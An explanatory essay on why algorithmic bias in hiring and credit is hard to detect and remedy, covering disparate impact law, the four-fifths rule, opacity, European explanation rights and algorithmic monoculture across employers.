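# Why algorithmic bias is hard to remedy: hidden decisions, scale and victims who cannot be named

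## What algorithmic bias is and how discrimination is normally remedied

Algorithmic bias is a systematic disadvantage that an automated system imposes on a group of people without adequate justification. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, landlords to screen tenants, banks to decide on loans, and public agencies to decide who receives a benefit. The disadvantage must be systematic because a system that makes mistakes at random is inaccurate but does not hold one group back more than another. It must also lack adequate justification because some disadvantages have a good reason. For example, an eyesight test for bus drivers excludes blind applicants, but hardly anyone would call it biased.

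Anti-discrimination law covers only certain traits, including race, sex, age and disability. People who share such a trait form a protected group. The United States has separate statutes for employment, housing, credit and education, fields in which, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, people had deliberately used discrimination to keep some groups subordinate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment. Although Congress wrote it long before employers bought screening software, it applies to software as it does to any other way of choosing staff.

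### From old personnel files to a rejection

Suppose a software company, the vendor, sells a hiring screen to a chain of shops, the deployer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people. The screen was built with machine learning, so nobody wrote the rules for choosing. The vendor gave a program the files of many of the chain's past employees as examples, and the program looked for features associated with being a good employee.

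Bias can enter an algorithmic system when an employer defines what a good employee is, before the program processes any files. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2018 study for the Council of Europe by the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, gives the example of an employer that counts people as good employees if they are rarely late. Poorer staff often live further out and depend on unreliable transport, so they arrive late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, this definition puts them at a disadvantage, even where they do better than their colleagues at everything else.

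A program can also reproduce prejudice in the records it is trained on. In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places built a program to sort them and trained it on past admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the human selectors had done so. A British medical journal remarked at the time that the program "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...".

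Deleting race and sex from the files does not solve this, since other inputs carry the same information. A postcode is the usual example of such a proxy: a permitted input that partly reveals a protected trait. COMPAS, a system that some US courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again, does not take skin colour or ethnic origin as an input. Yet the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues found in 2016, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, recounts, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a higher-risk label. (The vendor disputed that way of measuring fairness.)

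Once trained, the shop chain's screen gives each new application a score, say from 0 to 100. The chain sends applicants who score 70 or more to a recruiter and the rest a standard email. The chain chose the threshold of 70 itself, perhaps because its recruiters have time for only so many interviews. With a threshold, a small difference in score can determine whether someone gets an interview. If the patterns in the old files lower every woman's score by three points, a woman who would have scored 90 still gets an interview, and one who would have scored 40 still does not. The three points change the outcome only for women who would have scored 70, 71 or 72, who lose a chance at the job and its wages.

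A person often makes the final decision after seeing the score, but this is a limited safeguard because people tend to follow a computer's recommendation, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. A recruiter with hundreds of files and little time may just approve the system's suggestions. Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore treats the risks of fully and partly automated decisions as much the same.

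### Treatment and impact

The rejected applicant might sue under either of two theories in American law. Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Software can do this openly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The case settled, and is one of 15 American enforcement actions collected in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025).

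Evidence of intent is seldom that plain, so the courts have devised a sequence of burdens for less obvious cases. The applicant must first show that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, that the employer turned her down, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and she must prove that this reason is a pretext. Against the shop chain, she would probably fail to prove this, because the chain can cite her score of 69 and may sincerely believe in it.

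Disparate impact, known in Europe as indirect discrimination, does not require intent. It occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The European Court of Human Rights refers to the "disproportionately prejudicial effects" of a general policy, and accepts a defence only if the policy pursues a legitimate aim by reasonably proportionate means. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that this standard is open-ended, so it is not always clear in advance whether a practice breaches it. Most unlawful algorithmic bias will fall into this category, because the people who build and buy these systems rarely intend to exclude anyone.

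The American version of the doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power required employees at its Dan River plant in North Carolina to have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests before they could move into better jobs. It introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. Neither requirement was meant to measure whether a person could do a particular job. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Black employees who had sued, holding that Title VII prohibits practices that are ["fair in form, but discriminatory in operation"] unless business necessity justifies them. The court added that Congress had not meant to guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications, only to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

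Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, but someone who challenges a government system under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee must still show a discriminatory purpose.

### The three steps, and the four-fifths rule

To bring a disparate-impact case against the shop chain, the woman who scored 69 would first have to show statistically that women pass the screen at a markedly lower rate than men, and that the screen, rather than another part of the hiring process, causes the gap.

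If she can do that, the burden shifts to the chain, which under Title VII must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* quoted those words in a dispute over the cutoff score that Philadelphia's regional transit authority applied to entry-level applicants, so an employer may have to defend its cutoff score as well as the test itself.

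Even if the chain proves its case, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Such an alternative could be hard to specify for a human interviewer, but for software it might be the same model without the postcode, or one the vendor trains on sales figures instead of punctuality. Somebody has to build and test that alternative, though, and Chien and colleagues list the search for an equally accurate, less discriminatory algorithm among five problems on which legal investigators need better tools.

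The usual standard for judging how large a gap between groups counts comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and other federal agencies issued in 1978. The agencies divide a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), they generally regard a result below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact.

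Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the chain, and 500 of the men and 350 of the women pass the screen. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.70, which is below the standard of 0.80. If 400 women had passed, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the chain would have met the standard.

The EEOC itself has called this rule "merely a rule of thumb", and the journal article *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* calls it arbitrary. Courts give the Guidelines weight but need not follow them, because they are not law. The rule can mislead when few people are tested. If ten of 20 men and seven of 20 women pass, the ratio is again 0.70, but the difference is only three people and could easily be luck. The rule can also be too lenient. If 98% of men and 80% of women pass, the ratio is about 0.82, which satisfies the rule, although women fail ten times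 as often as men.

### Remedies, and who has to ask for them

A discrimination claim that succeeds or settles leads to one or more of three remedies. Compensation makes up for what a person lost, such as wages. An order to change conduct requires the defendant to drop or repair the practice. A penalty is paid to the state and is meant to punish and deter. In employment cases, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 allows punitive damages and damages for distress only where the discrimination was intentional, so a disparate-impact claimant can seek back pay and an order to change conduct but not those damages.

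The Department of Justice's June 2022 settlement with Meta over the delivery of housing advertisements on Facebook combined two of the three. Meta had to stop using traits such as race and sex to target those advertisements and develop a system that did not discriminate. It also paid $115,054, the most that the Fair Housing Act allowed. That amount is negligible for a company of Meta's size, so any force the settlement had came from the order to change its practices.

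Remedies of this kind mostly depend on a complaint. Someone has to notice an injury, suspect discrimination, take the matter to an agency or a court, and prove it. *Griggs* shows this process under good conditions. The appeals court recorded in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1970) that the Dan River plant had 95 employees when the case began. Fourteen were Black, and 13 of them were plaintiffs. They knew what the company required and who lacked it, and they could see which departments their white colleagues worked in.

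Agencies can also act on their own initiative. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition that allegedly mistook customers for shoplifters, and was especially likely to do so for women and for Black, Latino and Asian customers. But there are few such cases. The law firm Littler (2026) counts about 97 substantive lawsuits by the EEOC in the year to September 2026, covering every kind of employment discrimination nationwide. The 15 actions that Chien and colleagues found in a search up to May 2025 are not a complete count, because the search excluded cases that merely asserted discrimination. We also can't tell from a low count whether biased systems are rare or just rarely caught.

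In the United States the burden on private complainants is growing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw argues in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that this makes it difficult for the EEOC to pursue cases of unintended bias in hiring technology. On 9 June 2026 the Department of Justice went further, announcing a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines push employers into racial discrimination, because an employer who fears liability for unequal numbers may start hiring by race. The opinion is summarised in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*.

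The opinion also loosens the second step described above. An employer would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. Most commercial hiring screens could probably meet that test, because a vendor can usually find some link between its scores and performance at work. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, but it leaves more of the enforcement to people who believe that a system has wronged them.

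### The claim and its rival

Whether those people can do the work is disputed. Many scholars and campaigners hold that algorithmic bias is unusually hard to prevent and redress because it is hidden, large in scale and hard to attribute. A customer whose bank refuses a loan online sees neither the reason nor whether the system refuses women more often than men. One system can apply the same flaw to everyone who applies to any organisation that buys it. Statistics may establish that too few women passed a screen without identifying the women who would otherwise have passed.

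An opposing view is that algorithms are easier to police than people, mainly because investigators can examine and rerun a program but not a manager's mind. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks current law has severe weaknesses, but he partly agrees. He accepts that algorithms may discriminate less than the people they replace and can reveal discrimination that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Much depends, he argues, on whether we compare algorithms with real human decisions or with those of an ideal world. That choice of comparison also matters for redress. The workers at Dan River could see the barrier they faced, but many applicants rejected by human recruiters never learn why either.

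## How biased decisions stay hidden from the people they affect

Unlike the workers at Dan River, the woman who scored 69 on the shop chain's screen has only a standard rejection email. To bring a disparate-impact claim, she would have to learn that software scored her, whose software it was, why her score fell short, how applicants with similar records fared, and how women as a group fared compared with men. A woman who never saw the vacancy doesn't have the email either, so she would first have to discover that the job existed.

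### Adverts that never appear and software that nobody mentions

Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same vacancies for all its readers, an online platform picks advertisements for each user, so a woman who never sees one has no rejection to complain about. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Amit Datta and colleagues simulated internet users, declared some male and others female, and recorded the advertisements that Google showed them. The simulated men more often saw advertisements from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries. The reason remains unclear. The advertiser may have asked for men, or the system may have learnt that men clicked more often. The researchers could detect the difference because they controlled many profiles that differed only in sex, whereas a job seeker sees only her own screen. In one of the 15 enforcement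 actions that Chien and colleagues collected, a group called Real Women in Trucking accuses Meta of using gender and age to choose who saw job advertisements.

People who apply for a job may not know that a program assessed them. Illinois requires employers to disclose the use of AI in job interviews, but where no such rule exists, applicants may get the same standard email whether a recruiter or a program made the decision. If a hospital passes over a patient for extra care because of a risk score, the patient may never learn that the score existed. Even job applicants who know about the software may not know which vendor supplied it. They deal only with the employer, while the vendor may hold the design, the test results and the record of how the system performed for other customers.

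### Missing reasons and missing comparisons

Whether a rejected applicant can expect a reason depends on what she applied for. American lenders must explain a refusal of credit, but federal law does not make them explain the amount or terms of credit they grant, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). A woman whose card has a very low limit therefore has no right to know why. American employers usually do not have to give rejected applicants a reason.

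Even a deployer that wanted to explain a decision might find it difficult. Most people lack the expertise to follow how a machine-learning system reaches a result, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that even its builders may not know how it will behave on new data. Companies also invoke trade secrecy. A court can order them to disclose a secret, but disclosure does not make a complicated model easier to understand.

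The woman who scored 69 would need other applicants' files to learn how comparable people fared, and she has no way of getting them. Applicants rejected by a human recruiter have the same problem. She would need the chain's complete records to learn the results for women as a whole. Even complete records might not show how some other groups fared, because European data protection law strictly limits the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex. An employer that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity cannot easily check whether its screen rejects one ethnic group more often. Discrimination can therefore stay hidden from the organisation responsible as well as from its victims. Chien and colleagues count missing group data among the main obstacles for American investigators too.

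The European Union (EU) relaxed those limits in July 2026, when it amended its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that a new Article 4a lets vendors and deployers of any AI system process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a explicitly does not require anyone to look for bias, so a deployer that suspects its system is biased may prefer not to produce evidence of it.

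People who dispute that algorithmic bias is unusually hard to police still agree that information is missing. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler argue that existing law is better suited to algorithms than to people, but they accept that plaintiffs "cannot challenge what they cannot see".

### The Apple Card complaints

Married couples can easily compare how a lender treats each spouse. Apple launched the Apple Card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which set the credit policy and made the decisions. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he too got much better terms than his wife, although they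 shared their accounts and assets. Within days the bank reviewed the files and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new cardholders wait six months before appealing.

In its investigation, the New York regulator read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. For each person who had complained, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, debts and missed payments. Spouses who thought of their finances as shared typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit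 line while the other had a single card.

Comparing the husband and wife exposed the gap, but it was a poor test of discrimination because a lender assesses each person's own borrowing history, even when two people share a household. A woman rejected for a job could make the same mistake by comparing herself with a male friend who got an interview.

The regulator's finding is also limited, because its regression estimates only the difference between men and women that remains after allowing for factors such as income, debt and credit history. The regression can show that similar applicants received similar terms, but not whether women received lower limits on average. The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that credit scores can carry past discrimination forward even when a lender uses them lawfully, and that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualify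 for less credit, at a higher cost, than white men. It did not publish the average limits for each sex, so outsiders cannot tell how large the unadjusted gap was.

The people who complained about the Apple Card had generally had no trouble getting credit before, and almost all of them complained because the decision was therefore a surprise. They were not typical of the people whom lenders treat badly, since someone used to refusals would have had less reason to be surprised. An agency that relied on complaints to find biased lending would hear mostly from people with good credit, some of whom had suffered no discrimination.

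### Groups without a name

The Apple Card couples at least knew which groups to compare. Machine-learning systems often sort people by features that have no everyday name. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, calls the results algorithmic groups. Some are easy to describe, such as dog owners or video gamers, while others share a pattern of mouse movements or of pixels in a photograph. Wachter's examples include Dutch insurers that charge more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A, and lenders that assess applicants partly by how fast they scroll through a website. She also cites evidence that job applicants do better if they apply through the Chrome browser than through one that came with their computer.

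Lawyers call a trait such as age immutable because a person cannot change it. Anyone can change browsers, but Wachter argues that a feature like this becomes immutable in practice if people do not know that it counts or cannot tell what to do about it. She calls this artificial immutability and gives five causes:

- Opacity: people do not know which group a system has put them in, or what defines it.
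- Vagueness: a bank may say that it considers online behaviour without saying what good online behaviour is.
- Instability: the criteria may change as the system learns, so preparing for them is futile.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: a system may record things that people do not consciously control, such as eye movements in a video interview.
- Lack of a social concept: nobody thinks of people with a certain clicking pattern as a group.

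This last cause does the most to keep bias hidden. A woman who suspects a hiring screen is biased can ask other women how they got on, and organisations exist that might help her. People who lose out because of how they scroll have no way to find one another. They would also struggle to bring a claim, because a claimant normally has to point to comparable people outside the group who were treated better, and here neither the group nor the people outside it are recognisable.

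Wachter restricts her theory to groups that do not correlate with a protected trait. If people who scroll slowly were mostly over 60, scrolling speed would be a proxy for age and the ordinary law of indirect discrimination would apply. That law would not protect them if they were a random cross-section of the public. Wachter acknowledges that some scholars would then consider scrolling speed a fairer criterion than the alternatives because it ignores protected traits. She wants the legal test to be whether people have control over the criteria that decide their access to jobs, loans and other important goods.

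That would be a large extension. Many sensible criteria are partly outside a person's control, and Wachter allows exceptions for genuine job requirements. It is also unclear how much lasting harm these groups suffer. Wachter notes that systems constantly regroup people, so someone whom one lender marks down for scrolling slowly may do well with the next. But people can also struggle to recognise the group where the law does apply. If a screening system rejects a 62-year-old for scrolling slowly, the applicant sees only the rejection and has no reason to connect it with age.

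### How rarely people complain, and how angry others get

People who suspect discrimination seldom report it. In 2017, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights published a survey of about 25,500 people with immigrant or ethnic minority backgrounds. Of those who felt they had suffered discrimination, 12% had reported the most recent incident. In the agency's 2023 survey of people of African descent, the figure for racial discrimination was 9%. The agency did not ask about algorithms in particular, and its percentages exclude people who never noticed discrimination, such as applicants who did not suspect that a screen had treated them unfairly. The share of algorithmic cases that lead to a complaint is therefore probably lower, though these surveys cannot show by how much.

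Public anger can put pressure on a company even when few victims complain, as the Apple Card affair showed. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments on whether software weakens this pressure. In one, 770 Americans read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers because the first stage of its selection process systematically gave women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 among participants who read that a human resources specialist had done the rating and 61 among those who read that an algorithm had.

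The effect size was 0.42, measured by Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of people's answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The first 240 participants had not shown a statistically significant difference in outrage, so the researchers enlarged the sample. Five further studies with slightly different scenarios all found less outrage at the algorithm. The largest effect, 0.80, came from the smallest sample, of 122 people. The best estimate for the general public is probably the 0.26 found in a roughly representative British sample of 1,503 people.

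The researchers attribute the gap in outrage to motive, since participants saw the algorithm as less prejudiced than the human. To test this, they told some participants that the algorithm came from a company known for its hostility to women. Outrage at the algorithm then averaged 5.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.85 for a human discriminator. When the company was known for treating women well, outrage averaged 4.96. Ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain the gap. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at the human and at the algorithm.

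The results are weaker for anger at the company, which matters more for redress because people can sue or boycott the company. In another experiment, participants rated their outrage at the company before and after they learned of the discrimination. Their outrage rose from 11 to 60 when the company used a human screener and from 24 to 65 when it used an algorithm. The rise was smaller with the algorithm only because people disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, and the final difference was not statistically significant. In a different experiment, participants judged a discriminating company slightly less harshly if it had used an algorithm, at 54 out of 100 rather than 60. Bigman and colleagues also report that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm.

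Even the finding about motive is unsettled. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reports the opposite from four studies with 1,252 participants. Bigman and colleagues also told participants in their scenarios that discrimination had taken place. Their results therefore concern how people react to a public scandal, and most biased decisions never become public.

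### What European law lets people find out

European law gives people more rights to information than American law does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, anyone can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Article 22 adds a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives automated credit scoring and online recruitment as examples.

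An organisation may still make such decisions if the person consents, if a contract with the person requires it, or if a law authorises it. Where it relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. It must also disclose that it makes automated decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, because a bank could argue that an employee had made the final decision after looking at a score. The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed that gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself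 an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, she could have been left with no explanation, since the lender could say it did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose hiring scores largely determine who gets an interview could owe applicants an explanation. A score that plays only a minor part would still fall outside the rule.

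In February 2025, the court ruled on a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides whether secrecy should limit what the customer learns.

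The EU AI Act's *Article 86* goes further in one respect, since it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Many systems used in employment, education and access to essential services are high-risk. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

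Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act's general start date. But the Future of Privacy Forum reports that, under the July 2026 amendments, the rules classifying these systems as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so rejected applicants probably cannot rely on it before then.

All these explanation rights depend on someone asking, which an applicant can do if she knows she has lost something and suspects that software played a part. They do little for a woman who never saw the advertisement, because she wouldn't know to ask.

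### Why one explanation does not reveal a pattern

Suppose the shop chain operated in the EU and answered the woman's request in full. It might tell her that she scored 69 against a threshold of 70, losing four points for a long commute and two for a gap in employment. All of this could be true, and a man with the same commute and gap might have lost the same six points. The explanation would help her decide whether to reapply. But she would need to see the other applications to find out whether women lose more points than men overall for commutes and employment gaps, and her right of access covers only her own data.

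She would not learn much more by asking other applicants. In the earlier example, the screen passed 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women. Suppose she finds ten women who applied and learns that three of them passed. If the screen passed women at the same 50% rate as men, a result that low or lower would occur about 17% of the time. At the actual rate of 35%, it would occur about 51% of the time. Three passes out of ten are therefore a reason for suspicion, but far from proof. If she had all 2,000 results, she could see that luck was extremely unlikely to explain the gap. She would learn more about discrimination from the published pass rates for men and women than from a perfect account of her own score.

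Explanations of many applicants' scores can expose unequal treatment that pass rates miss. A screen might favour women on one input and penalise them on another, so the effects cancel out and both sexes pass equally often. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test that can detect this. The investigator explains each person's score by calculating how much each input raised or lowered it, then trains a second program to guess people's protected group from those numbers alone. If the program guesses better than chance, the screen is treating the groups differently. The investigator needs explanations for many applicants and must know each one's group, so a rejected applicant could not run the test alone.

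Even with full access, investigators may be unable to tell whether a system treats the smallest groups fairly. An investigator who looks separately at older women from one ethnic minority may have only a handful of applicants. Ferrara calls this a "no-power zone", where there are too few data to reject the hypothesis that the system is fair, even if it is unfair.

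## How one system repeats the same bias across many decisions

One employer may have too few applicants for a bias to show up, but a vendor can sell the same biased system to hundreds of employers. Kyle Behm applied for job after job without success. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) retell his story in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, although they think critics exaggerate the dangers of shared algorithms.

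Algorithmic monoculture means that many deployers rely on the same system, or on systems from the same vendor. The term comes from farming, where one pest can destroy every field if all the farmers plant the same crop. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. In May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used the same vendor, HireVue.

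### Ten rejections from one screen

Part of the problem is that a biased screening system can harm more applicants than a prejudiced recruiter, who sees only some of the files. The shop chain's screen passed 350 of 1,000 women, 150 fewer than would have passed at the men's rate. If nine other chains bought the same screen and attracted similar applicants, the shortfall across all ten would be 1,500.

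For an individual applicant, uniformity matters more. Recruiters disagree, so an applicant rejected by one for a bad reason may be accepted by another. Suppose a woman applies to ten employers, and each employer's screen rejects 60% of applicants. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. If all ten employers use an identical screen, she gets the same result from each, so the chance is 60%.

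Real systems lie between these extremes. If the ten employers split evenly between two vendors whose decisions are independent, the chance of ten rejections is 36%. With five vendors, it is about 8%. But separate vendors are rarely fully independent, since they may train their programs on similar data. A single vendor may also build a different model for each customer, and some products score inconsistently. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

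The arithmetic covers only the screening stage, so it overstates the effect on employment. Suppose 100 people apply to all ten employers, and each employer interviews 40 of them and hires four. With an identical screen, the same 40 people get all 400 interviews and then all 40 jobs. With independent screens, almost everyone gets at least one interview, but there are still only 40 jobs, so 60 people go without. Hedden and Raghavan therefore argue that a shared algorithm may change which people end up jobless but should not much change how many do.

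Hedden and Raghavan's argument is weaker outside hiring. A lender can approve everyone who scores above its threshold, because it doesn't have a fixed number of loans to give. If ten lenders assess people differently, more applicants will be approved by at least one of them than if all ten used the same system. Hedden and Raghavan accept this reasoning for fixed thresholds but consider it unrealistic for jobs, because using a variety of algorithms would have to create more vacancies.

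Using different screens also helps a protected group less if every screen is biased against it. If ten screens each pass 50% of men and 35% of women, and their decisions are independent, about 13 in every 1,000 women and one in every 1,000 men will fail all ten. With one shared screen, the figures are 650 women and 500 men per 1,000. Different screens therefore let most people of both sexes pass at least one, but the few who fail them all are nearly all women.

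### Why a more accurate screen can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared screen does not guarantee better hiring overall, even if it is more accurate than employers' own recruiters. Employers might cite that accuracy to defend using one.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm from an outside vendor. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the second-ranked candidate on the shared list. If the second firm uses its own recruiter instead, it gets an independent ranking of the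 remaining candidates.

Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. The recruiters and the algorithm rank them with errors that follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies the likelihood of a ranking by 0.5 for a recruiter and by 0.46 for the algorithm. A recruiter therefore puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average worth of the person a firm hires.

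| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. They average 61.8, but would have averaged 62.1 if both had kept their recruiters.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, because a good candidate is then more likely to remain. The paradox arises only when the algorithm's advantage is limited, since a sufficiently accurate algorithm would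 leave both firms better off.

The loss in the example is tiny, and more recent work suggests that losses of this kind are limited. Raghavan, who co-wrote both papers, now describes the gap in the 2021 model as modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models a hiring market in which shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that results can improve drastically if firms think strategically about the algorithm's output instead of simply following it. The assumption that recruiters err independently also favours them, because hiring managers tend to share certain biases, such as overrating attractive applicants and underrating those with a foreign accent.

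Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that a shared algorithm will fail to learn. If the first few people hired from some group happen to do badly, a screen that always picks the applicants with the best record will stop picking that group, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each picking the one with the better record so far. When everyone saw the same record, the evidence pointed to the wrong option more often than when separate groups kept separate records. A shared algorithm could avoid this problem by trying applicants about whom it has little evidence. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a large American company in which an algorithm of this kind chose a more diverse set of candidates. But they doubt firms would want one, because each firm would bear the cost of experiments that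 mostly helped later users.

### When being shut out everywhere is a wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whom Hedden and Raghavan treat as leading critics of monoculture, ask when a rejected person has a moral complaint. An employer who interviews only applicants with purple shoelaces is being foolish, but Creel and Hellman argue that this does not in itself wrong the people turned away, because employers have no duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. Refusing someone because of race does wrong that person, and ignoring criteria the employer had promised to use may also do so.

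Creel and Hellman judge a rule differently when it governs a whole sector. If most employers insisted on purple shoelaces, people without them would be shut out of many jobs. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from so many important opportunities requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. A rule that predicts good work is justified only by its benefit to the companies using it, which may not be enough if the harm is severe. The complaint is stronger when more employers or lenders use the rule and when the job or loan matters more to a person's life.

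This argument applies to people whom discrimination law does not protect, such as Wachter's applicants who are disadvantaged because they scroll slowly. It also applies to a system that passes every common test of fairness between groups, because such a system can still misjudge the same individuals each time they apply.

Creel and Hellman's main remedy is to vary which model is used across decisions. They imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are well qualified. One model identifies all ten except Alice, and an equally accurate model identifies all ten except Juan. If a vendor sells only one of these models to every employer, either Alice or Juan is shut out of every job. If the vendor instead chose between the models at random for each decision, both would get some interviews, with little or no loss to employers. Creel and Hellman would also make it illegal for one company or its algorithms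 to dominate hiring in a sector, though they warn that rival vendors' models may make the same mistakes if they are trained on similar data.

Hedden and Raghavan object that passing a screen is of little value to someone who still does not get the job. Random choice also does not remove a bias that all the models share. If every available model gives women unfairly low scores, choosing among them at random spreads the rejections over more women but does not narrow the gap between women and men.

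### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues were the first to study the decisions of a deployed hiring system across many employers. The vendor pymetrics gave them records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Pymetrics assessed people through short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model by comparing the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role with random profiles from its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters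 to read. They did not see whom the employers eventually hired.

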